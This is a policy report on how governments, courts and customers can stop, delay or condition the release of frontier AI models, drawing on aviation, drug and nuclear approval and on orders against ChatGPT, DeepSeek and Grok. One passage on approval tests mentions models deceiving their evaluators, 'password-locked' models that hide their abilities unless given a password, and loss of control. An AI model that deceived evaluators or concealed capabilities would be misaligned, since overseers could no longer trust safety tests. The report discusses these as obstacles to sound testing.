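# Levers for controlling the release of frontier AI models: hard stops, conditional gates, waiting periods and soft pressure

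## What it means to control the release of an AI model

An AI model is released, or deployed, when its developer lets people outside the company use it. In the United States, developers long decided for themselves when to do this. In June 2026 the federal government intervened twice. It forced Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to take two of them offline, and it asked OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to hold back a new model just before launch. Most people could not use the models in either case, but the two cases were very different legally. Anthropic disputed its order but had to comply, Fortune (2026) reported, while OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary.

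Anyone who can stop, delay, set conditions on or influence the release of an AI model holds a lever over it. Governments, courts, large customers and the developers themselves all hold levers. The most important feature of a lever is what its holder can make happen when the developer would rather release the model.

This report covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. Which models qualify therefore changes as capabilities improve. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of California's governor, counted Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 as frontier models in March 2025, but neither would qualify now. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) instead defined frontier models as highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten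 public safety, but acknowledged that this definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use.

Legislators therefore use a compute threshold, a set amount of arithmetic performed in training, as a stand-in. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, sets the threshold ten times lower and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities". A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations thus falls under the European presumption but outside the California definition. The main attraction of compute thresholds is that a developer can work out the figure before training starts. Their weakness is that better data or algorithms can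 produce a stronger model with less compute. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and want policymakers to be able to replace the measure itself as well as the number.

### From training to release

A frontier model typically passes through training, internal use, testing, a limited preview and a hosted release, and developers later release the weights of a few models. These stages overlap, and someone could intervene at each one.

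In training, the developer runs large amounts of data through the model on thousands of specialised chips to produce a set of numerical parameters, called the weights. A government could require a licence before training begins. Staff start using the model internally as soon as it is good enough, often well before launch, and a lever that applies only to release does not cover this use. SB 53 requires large developers to send a state office regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, but they do not need permission to continue that use.

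Testing overlaps with both. The developer's staff test the model. Other testers may include third-party assessors (independent organisations that examine models or safety practices) or a government body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. An authority can make the launch depend on the results.

In a limited preview, a small group of partners gets the model first, and whoever picks the partners has a say in the release. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, as The Information reported. The next stage is hosted release, in which customers send requests over the internet to a model running on computers the developer controls. The developer can still switch the model off, and an authority can order the developer to do so. Some developers also publish the weights for anyone to download, after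 which no order can recall the copies.

Statutes differ on where in this sequence deployment begins. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving the model to a government tester is therefore not deployment, but a preview in which partners use it in their work probably is. The EU's AI Act uses the term "placing on the market", which Article 3, in the Commission's text, defines as the first supply of a model in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. A developer can use a model heavily for months without meeting either definition.

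### Four kinds of lever

Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023 that regulating frontier AI would require processes for setting safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and mechanisms to make developers comply. The compliance mechanisms they discussed included voluntary certification, penalties imposed by a supervisor, and licences. Other surveys usually sort governance tools by the institution that holds them or by their function. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists actors, such as companies, states and standards bodies, and the levers available to each. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) goes through the stages of risk management, including the deployment decision, and names who is best placed to solve each problem. These classifications help readers work out whom to persuade, but they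 are less useful for judging whether a given tool can keep a finished model off the market, because a category such as "compliance" can include both voluntary certificates and licences.

The four kinds of lever differ in what happens to the release if the authority does nothing and in what happens if the developer refuses to comply.

A hard stop is a binding order that forbids or ends a release. A conditional gate is a rule that makes release unlawful until the developer meets a stated condition, which an authority must usually confirm, much as an airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers. A waiting period is a fixed time before release, after which the developer may proceed unless someone with the power to object has done so. Soft pressure is anything that makes releasing a model more or less attractive to the developer without forbidding it.

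| Lever | If the authority does nothing | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | The release goes ahead at once | The release is unlawful |
| Conditional gate | The release never becomes lawful | The release is unlawful |
| Waiting period | The release goes ahead when the time is up | The release is unlawful until then |
| Soft pressure | The release goes ahead at once | The release is lawful but may cost more |

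The default, shown in the middle column, deserves more attention than it usually gets. Hard stops and gates are equally binding, but they put the burden of acting on different people. An agency that has too few experts or is distracted by a crisis will let dangerous models through if it can only issue orders. If the same agency runs a gate, its backlog will hold up harmless models along with dangerous ones. Anderljung and colleagues worried about this shortage of expertise, and they thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches looked inadequate.

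Some rules are hard to classify. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a model. This is formally a condition, and breaking it can bring civil penalties, but the developer can meet it without any official approving the report's contents. The state cannot use the requirement to hold back a model, so the requirement works more like soft pressure than a conditional gate.

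### The same launch under each lever

Suppose that an invented company, Larch, has finished a model and wants to launch it as a hosted service on Monday 1 March.

Under a hard-stop law, an agency may forbid any release that it judges dangerous. If the agency issues no order, Larch launches on Monday and is still selling on 1 April. If the agency issues an order on Monday morning, before the launch, Larch may not launch. It may keep training the model and using it in-house, unless the order covers that too, and it may challenge the order in court. On 1 April the launch is still unlawful unless the agency has lifted the order, the order has expired or a judge has suspended it. If the agency issues the order on Monday afternoon, a few hours after the launch, Larch must switch the service off.

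Now suppose the law contains a gate, and Larch can't launch until the agency approves its safety tests. Larch applied in January and has heard nothing. Launching on Monday or on 1 April would break the law, however safe the model is. In the meantime, Larch can press for a decision and perhaps sue for one.

With a waiting period of thirty days, Larch's launch date depends on when it gave notice. If it gives notice only on the Monday, it has to wait until Wednesday 31 March, and on 1 April it may sell the model even if no official has replied. Had it given notice on 30 January, it could have launched on the Monday as planned. A developer that can file while it is still testing may therefore lose no time. What the agency gains depends on its other powers. If it can object, and does so on day twenty, Larch faces a hard stop from then on. If it cannot, the thirty days only give officials time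 to patch vulnerable software or warn hospitals and banks.

Soft pressure might come from Larch's largest customer, a government department that has announced it will drop any supplier that launches without an outside audit. Larch could still launch on Monday without one and keep selling on 1 April, though it might lose the department's business. Its decision will depend on whether the contract is worth more than getting to market before its rivals.

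### Other differences between levers

Two levers of the same kind, such as two hard stops, can be very unequal in practice. One difference is who decides. Under Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026 and published by the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Sometimes the developer decides. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting a deployment among the elements those policies share.

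Controls also differ in what triggers them, which can be an amount of compute, a measured capability, or a worry that arises later. A developer can check on its own whether a model exceeds a compute threshold. The threshold in the executive order rests on a classified test of hacking ability, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model exceeds it.

Levers also differ in whether they apply before or after release. Anderljung and colleagues contrasted penalties, which follow a breach, with licences, which are meant to prevent one. Their account of the technology supports having both. Action after release comes too late if criminals have already stolen or copied the model, which they may do. But tests before release can't settle how dangerous a model is, because users keep discovering abilities that the developer missed, and new tools and fine-tuning add others after launch.

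How much a lever harms the developer when the authority is wrong depends on the lever's speed, duration and reversibility. An order can take effect within hours, whereas the European Commission must give a company its preliminary findings and a hearing before imposing a fine. Some measures have an end date, and others last until somebody lifts them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists reversibility "once safety is assured" among the things the designers of a halt must consider. Switching a hosted model back on is technically easy, but its customers may have left by then.

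Control also depends on the penalties for defiance and the role of the courts. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, in the Commission's text, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, a large sum, but one it could pay if a launch were worth enough to it. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The executive order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the US government, so a developer unhappy with its treatment could not base a lawsuit on the order itself.

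### Requests that work like orders

One law can contain several levers. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the EU's AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with a developer, which is soft pressure. If the developer of one of the riskiest models offers commitments to reduce a danger, the Commission can make them binding. The Commission can also "request" that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This request is in effect a hard stop, because a developer that ignores it can be fined under Article 101.

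The American request to OpenAI carried no such penalty. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked the company to limit its model GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The executive order of that month describes early government access as voluntary and states that its provisions do not authorize mandatory licensing. OpenAI still agreed, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The Information reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The preview began on 26 June. After CAISI tested the model, the administration gave what Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called a green light.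 OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, the day after that report, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

This was formally soft pressure, since no published rule made an open launch unlawful, but in practice it looked much like a gate. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner attributes the difference to an implicit threat, because the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic two weeks earlier and OpenAI had surely noticed. Conner infers this from the sequence of events, not from a recorded warning to OpenAI. OpenAI said that a short preview offered the best route to a wide release. Both explanations can be true, because a company that has just watched a competitor lose access to its market may see cooperation as the quickest route. A request gains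 the force of an order when the official who makes it has a real power in reserve and the developer believes the official would use it. After 12 June the power was no longer hypothetical, though it is harder to establish from outside how far OpenAI feared it.

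## Approval before release: aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors

Regulators have used conditional gates for decades in aviation, medicine and nuclear power, an approach scholars call approval regulation. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed design for applying it to frontier AI and takes most of its structure from how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft.

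### How an airliner gets its certificates

An American airliner needs three kinds of approval: a type certificate for the design, a production certificate for the factory, and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft.

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the route to the first two into seven phases. The manufacturer first briefs the agency and applies. The FAA then settles the certification basis, which is the list of rules that the particular design must meet. Salvador notes that large airliners must meet thousands of conditions, including having a way for a flight attendant to get into the cockpit if the pilots pass out. The FAA can write special conditions for design features that the rules don't cover, and it can also grant exemptions.

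Next the manufacturer drafts a plan for each rule, stating which test, analysis or simulation will show compliance. The FAA must accept the plan, so both sides know what counts as passing before the tests start. The manufacturer builds prototypes while FAA auditors examine the factory. Inspectors check the prototypes, and the FAA oversees ground and flight tests while the manufacturer corrects any faults. A final board confirms that the aircraft has met every requirement, and the FAA issues the type certificate.

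A manufacturer with a production certificate can get airworthiness certificates for further copies of an aircraft without proving anything more, according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*. Without one, it must present each finished aircraft to the agency for inspection. The FAA can later suspend or revoke the production certificate. The FAA's *Airworthiness Certification* puts the time to certify a new type at five to nine years, and a variant of an existing type at three to five.

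The FAA delegates some of its checks to manufacturers' employees, as federal law allows. These employees act on the agency's behalf, but the manufacturer pays their salaries. The practice dates from the 1920s. The FAA defends it as a way to multiply its expertise and denies that companies have ever certified their own aircraft. Its certification service has about 1,300 staff to cover nearly all US civil aviation. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), written by the committee's Democratic staff, 25 FAA engineers and project managers oversaw about 1,500 Boeing engineers who were acting for the agency, or about 60 each.

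### The Boeing 737 MAX

In January 2012 Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX as a variant of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down automatically. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

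MCAS used data from only one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down when nothing was wrong. Boeing assumed that pilots would correct this quickly, although most of them did not know that MCAS existed. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes evidence against that assumption from inside Boeing. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic", whereas federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA, and no rule required it to. Boeing also failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny. In 2016 a Boeing employee who acted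 for the FAA raised concerns inside the company about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, but did not pass them on to the agency.

On 29 October 2018 a sensor failed on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should handle the problem, and let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 the same sequence brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157 people, for a total of 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had acted.

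The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2021) concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old designs, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reported from the same audit that by 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification work to Boeing, including the plans that covered MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The inspector general avoided that term but agreed that Boeing's delegated staff were not independent enough.

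The grounding lasted 20 months. In a summary of its review, the FAA (2020) reported that over 40 full-time staff had spent more than 60,000 hours on the work. Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once per event and never to push further than the pilots could counter. The review also found an unlikely failure in the flight control computers that the original certification had missed and that needed a separate fix. The FAA (2020) told foreign regulators that before an aircraft could carry passengers again, its operator had to install the new software, reroute some wiring, test the sensors and make a trial flight. Airlines also had to train their pilots in simulators under FAA-approved programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* (2020). The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020)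 thus replaced a ban on the whole fleet with a condition that each aircraft had to meet.

The crashes and the grounding cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each delegated employee individually. Congress also barred the FAA from delegating work on safety-critical features until the FAA had checked the assumptions about how people would behave. Eleven months later the FAA had missed several of the law's deadlines.

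### Two gates for a medicine

US drug law began with something closer to a waiting period. In 1937 a liquid antibiotic containing a solvent used in antifreeze killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 60 days to object, and if it did nothing the company could sell the drug. When an application for the sedative thalidomide arrived in 1960, the FDA's examiner, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Thalidomide turned out to cause severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so that no new drug could go on sale until the FDA had approved it, and required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

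The FDA lets a drug trial begin unless it objects, but a company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. A company that wants to test a new drug on people files an application and may start 30 days after the FDA receives it, even if no official has replied. The FDA can stop the trial with a clinical hold, for instance if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk or the application contains too little information to judge the risk. Once a hold is in place, the company needs the FDA's permission to proceed. A trial exposes a limited number of volunteers, who are monitored by doctors, so a mistake by the FDA does less damage than it would after launch. A regulator could treat AI models similarly, requiring a waiting period before a limited preview and approval before general release.

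Clinical trials can take as long as a decade, and the FDA then takes 6 to 10 months to review the application, Salvador reports. The 6-month target applies to drugs that could significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the review period starts only after a 60-day check that the application is complete. These periods are targets, and a drug does not automatically go on sale if the FDA misses one.

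If the FDA is not satisfied, it sends a "complete response letter" listing the deficiencies. The letter carries no fine, but the company still may not sell the drug without approval. It can supply what is missing and resubmit, which usually adds two or six months depending on how much is new, or it can withdraw the application or ask for a hearing.

### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear regulators can't test a reactor's safety by letting it melt down, so they rely heavily on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular plant will be acceptably safe under stated conditions. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator's specialists look for flaws in it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests asking AI developers for something similar before a large training run, and later making release depend on independent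 tests. Safety cases are appealing for AI disasters that nobody could safely recreate as a test, but a reactor's safety case draws on well-understood physics, and AI has no equivalent.

The traditional American route to running a nuclear plant requires two approvals, a permit to build it and a licence to operate it. A newer route combines them in one licence, issued before construction, which lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass. The operator may not load fuel until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finds that the plant has met these requirements. Unit 3 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia got its licence in February 2012 and this finding in August 2022. The second check covers the plant as built rather than the plan, and it comes just before the step that makes an accident possible. Salvador's scheme for AI is similar. A developer would need authorisation to start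 training, would agree the release requirements with the regulator during training, and could deploy the model only after it passed the resulting tests.

### What a gate needs, and whether AI has it

Requiring approval before release works only if there is a good test for granting it. The FAA can refuse a commercial rocket launch if the expected number of casualties, which engineers calculate from debris, blast and toxic release, exceeds 0.0001. No one can calculate an equivalent figure for a frontier model. Testers can at least measure whether a model can break into a practice computer network. But there is no agreed test for loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop it. An examiner would have to know how a model will behave when it has a real opportunity, and Salvador cites experiments in which models deceived their evaluators. Researchers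 have also built "password-locked" models that imitate a weaker model unless the user enters a password. Salvador considers writing a complete list of release requirements perhaps the most threatening problem for approval before release.

Approval also assumes that the product stays the same. A pill made next year contains the same drug as the one in the trial, but AI developers fine-tune their models after launch, change the safety filters and connect new tools, and customers build products on top that the developer never tested. An AI regulator would have to decide which changes require a new approval, and the MAX shows how much can go wrong when a regulator treats a significant change as minor. The regulator would also need to confirm that the model on sale is the one it examined, since a developer could get one model certified and deploy another. Copying is easier to regulate in AI than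 in aviation, because copies of a model's weights are identical and no one needs to certify a factory.

Competent examiners are also scarce. Salvador cites a 2020 survey in which only about 5% of people with AI doctorates worked in government. The FAA responded to a similar shortage by relying on the manufacturer's engineers, and an AI regulator would be tempted to do the same, since the people who understand a new model best are usually those who built it. But an AI regulator would have far fewer products to examine than the FDA. A compute threshold might limit its work to a handful of developers and a few models a year.

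Finally, a regulator needs to be able to withdraw an approval, because some faults appear only in use. This is easier with a hosted model than with a fleet of airliners. But published weights cannot be recalled, so an examiner would have to be much surer before approving their release.

### When a gate is worth its cost

A gate makes society better off when

chance the model is dangerous × chance the test catches it × harm avoided > cost of delay + cost of wrongly held safe models

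The last term is the chance that the model is safe, times the chance that the test wrongly fails it, times the loss from holding a safe model back. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of frontier models are dangerous and that each of these would do $50 billion of harm if released. Suppose too that review delays every model at a cost of $300 million, and that holding back a safe one costs a further $2 billion. The table gives the result per model for four examiners.

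| Examiner | Dangerous models caught | Safe models wrongly held | Expected harm avoided | Expected cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good test | 80% | 10% | $800m | $496m | +$304m |
| Weak test | 30% | 10% | $300m | $496m | −$196m |
| Oversensitive test | 80% | 40% | $800m | $1,084m | −$284m |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | $1,000m | $2,260m | −$1,260m |

For the same models and the same delay, whether the gate does more good than harm depends on the test. If the test wrongly holds back 10% of safe models, it has to catch just under half of the dangerous ones for the gate to do as much good as harm. The last two rows show that making the test stricter is no substitute for making it more accurate.

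If a dangerous model would instead do $500 billion of damage, even the weak test yields a net gain of about $2.5 billion. But refusing every model would then yield $7.7 billion, slightly more than the good test's $7.5 billion. If harms are that large, at those odds, the case for a ban until the tests improve is stronger than the case for a gate.

Nobody knows the chance or size of the harm, so the formula can't settle the dispute. It also treats the share of dangerous models as fixed, but a developer that expects an examination may build a safer model. "Harm avoided" is less than the full harm if a rival not subject to the gate releases an equally dangerous model a month later.

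### The dispute over approval regulation for AI

Supporters base much of their case on those incentives. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies have a strong motive to obey the law because they cannot enter the market without approval, while rich technology firms budget for fines. Approval also forces a company to produce safety evidence it might otherwise never gather. Salvador adds that a frontier model is out of date within about a year, so a developer caught cheating would soon need another approval and might not get it. Boeing had less to fear because it brings out new designs far less often. Within the AI industry, OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed licensing before the US Senate in 2023, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for an aviation-style regime.

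Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell raise the most careful doubts in *An FDA for AI? Pitfalls and Plausibility of Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They point out that the regulated product is hard to define when several companies contribute to the finished system. Drug regulators can also estimate risks from large trials and a century of experience, while the worst harms from AI may be of a kind no one has seen. Salvador concedes most of this, but replies that a regulator could require developers to reduce each risk as far as is reasonably practicable, without needing precise probabilities, provided the risk starts below some clearly unacceptable level. That would make a gate workable but leave much to the examiner's judgement. Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, and think regulators could first learn from lighter rules and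 better testing.

Giving a regulator more discretion makes capture and political abuse easier. In July 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that an "FDA for AI" would probably punish companies the government disliked, a particular danger for a product that generates speech. But Cato considered the White House's informal control that summer worse in some ways. If Congress created the gate, the regulator would at least have to publish its reasons, allow appeals and stay within a written mandate. A new regulator might also reduce the risk of capture by restricting delegation from the start, since much of the damage in the MAX case came through delegation. This would require money for staff. Developers' fees could provide it, as industry fees provide slightly more than half of the FDA's budget for medical product safety, but they would also make the regulator depend on the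 companies it examines.

Licensing could also entrench large companies, because they can afford years of paperwork and start-ups can't. They may therefore welcome a licence that keeps competitors out. Belfield answers that only a few companies can pay for frontier training runs anyway, that compliance would add little to their costs, and that a compute threshold would exempt everyone else. His argument holds only while dangerous capabilities remain expensive. If cheaper methods let small firms build equally dangerous models, the regulator would have to either extend the burden to them or leave a gap. Belfield acknowledges that such advances would weaken the case for his scheme.

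### Would a gate violate the First Amendment?

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, meaning a rule that stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. If releasing a model is a form of speech, a gate is a prior restraint. In the main case, from the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal court agreed with him in 1996 that the program's source code was speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, read the later appeal ruling as excluding object code, the version that machines run and people do not normally read. By analogy, they expect courts to protect the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. The appeal ruling never became binding precedent, so the question remains open.

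Even if courts did protect models, Mark and Scher think a gate would probably survive as an "administrative" prior restraint, a licensing procedure with safeguards for the applicant. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide within a short, fixed time and go to court to keep a film banned, and it required the court to rule promptly. If judges applied the same standard to AI, a regulator could not leave an application unanswered indefinitely, and the gate would begin to resemble a waiting period. A rule against publishing AI research would face a much harder test, with the government having to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

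Both authors are sympathetic to strict controls, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to dangerous AI development. But they see administrative law as a bigger obstacle to a gate than free speech law. Courts now expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question this large, so a gate would need a new statute. The agency would then have to write its rules through procedures that may be too slow for AI. By the time it agreed on a test, developers could be several generations of models ahead.

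## Orders that take a product off the market

Regulators and courts can already order a company to stop selling a product that breaks existing law, while a licensing system for AI would probably need a new statute. Because the company doesn't need permission to launch, the authority has to notice the problem and act, usually after people have started using the product.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

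The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the processing of personal data, which includes almost anything a company does with information about an identifiable person. Article 58(2)(f) lets a national data protection authority impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing". A chatbot can't answer a logged-in user without processing that user's data, so a ban covering everyone in a country takes the service off the market there.

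The authority has to identify a breach of the GDPR but does not have to show that anyone suffered harm. Much of the burden of proof falls on the company, which must be able to demonstrate that it complies. The company can challenge the order in court, but if it ignores the order, it risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used an urgency procedure to order OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models, and did not check ages although its terms excluded children under 13. It also objected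 that ChatGPT made false statements about people. OpenAI said it believed it was complying with the law, but cut off users in Italy on 31 March.

On 11 April the Garante listed what OpenAI had to do by the end of the month to get the order suspended. The company had to publish a proper privacy notice, give a valid legal basis for training, ask new users their age, and let people object to the use of their data or have false information corrected or deleted. It had more time to build an age verification system and run an advertising campaign about data use. ChatGPT became available in Italy again on 28 April, after four weeks. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, had come out about two weeks before the order, but none of the Garante's requirements concerned the model's capabilities or dangers.

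The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024 for breaches that included its handling of training data and its failure to report the March 2023 bug. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026. The fine came 21 months after the bug, whereas the stop order had worked within a day and achieved most of its aims within a month, long before a court reviewed the case.

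Many Italians got around the order. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for evading blocks rose.

The Garante's order against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had less effect. In January 2025 the authority asked two DeepSeek companies what data they collected, where they kept it and whether they trained models on it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but the website remained reachable. DeepSeek had published the weights of its main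 model ten days earlier, and anyone in Italy who had downloaded them could run the model without sending DeepSeek any data. The Garante had more leverage over OpenAI, which had paying customers in Italy and wanted to stay.

The Garante could act alone against OpenAI in 2023 because the company had no establishment in the EU. OpenAI has since set one up in Ireland, so the Irish authority now leads on most complaints about it. Other national authorities can still issue urgent orders, but these apply only on their own territory and last at most three months.

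### The blocks on Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Grok often produced the images, including some of children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia blocked it the next day, and the Philippines followed within a week.

Officials in these countries could act against Grok under their existing powers over illegal online content, without deciding whether it was an acceptable AI model. A 2020 Indonesian regulation, for instance, lets the communications ministry have internet providers cut off a service that spreads prohibited material, without going to court first. Malaysia's regulator had sent X two notices in early January and found the replies inadequate because they relied on users to report abuse.

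Unlike the Garante's orders, blocks of this kind do not need the developer's cooperation, but users can get around them with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. The Philippines restored access after less than a week, Malaysia on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February. In each case the company had promised or introduced new restrictions on image editing, and Indonesia said it would block Grok again if the abuse resumed. Grok stayed online elsewhere throughout, although X announced some of the same restrictions for all its users in mid-January, when regulators in several other countries were also pressing it.

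### American orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The FTC has to prove that a practice is unfair or deceptive, either before its own administrative judge or in a federal court, but most companies settle. The settlement becomes an order, usually lasting 20 years, and a company that breaks it can be fined more than $50,000 per violation.

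Several settlements have required companies to destroy models. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, the company misled users about when it applied facial recognition to their pictures, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. A 2021 order required the company to delete those photos and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022 the FTC took similar action against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, whose weight-loss app had collected data from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. They paid $1.5 million and had to destroy any algorithms built with the data.

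The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl. In December 2023 the company accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for security. The FTC based its case on unfairness and on Rite Aid's breach of an earlier order, so it did not need to show that the company had lied about the technology.

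These remedies are severe but slow. Ever had closed months before its order, and Rite Aid had stopped using facial recognition in 2020. The FTC can seek a faster injunction from a federal court if it has reason to believe that a company is breaking the law or is about to. But it has never made a frontier developer delete a model. To do so, it would have to connect the model to data that the developer had obtained illegally. Developers can't reliably remove one source's influence from a finished model, so an order over a small part of the training data could destroy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. European authorities may have the same power. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates them, said in *Opinion 28/2024* that they could order a developer to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed data.

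The FTC has since retreated from one of its broader theories. In 2024 it accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant, of giving users the means to produce fake product reviews, and barred it from selling a review-writing tool. The complaint identified no fake reviews that customers had posted. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside, saying that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. But Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) notes press reports that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies by September 2026, and that it demanded documents on safety incidents from Anthropic and OpenAI in October.

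### How a court stops a company before trial

Anyone with a suitable legal claim can ask a court for an injunction, which orders someone to do something or to stop doing something. A court grants a permanent injunction only after the plaintiff has won the case, which may take years. To stop a company sooner, the plaintiff needs a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the trial unless a judge changes it or a higher court overturns it. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours or days, but it lasts only a short time.

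The federal test comes from *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The plaintiff must show that it is likely to win at trial, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that an injunction is in the public interest. The Supreme Court held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm was not enough. California's courts weigh the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm each side would suffer before trial, and a stronger showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on the other.

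State attorneys general have advantages over private plaintiffs. If a California statute specifically allows the government to seek an injunction and the government will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, though the defendant can rebut this. A private plaintiff doesn't get that presumption and normally has to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong.

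### The lawsuits against AI developers

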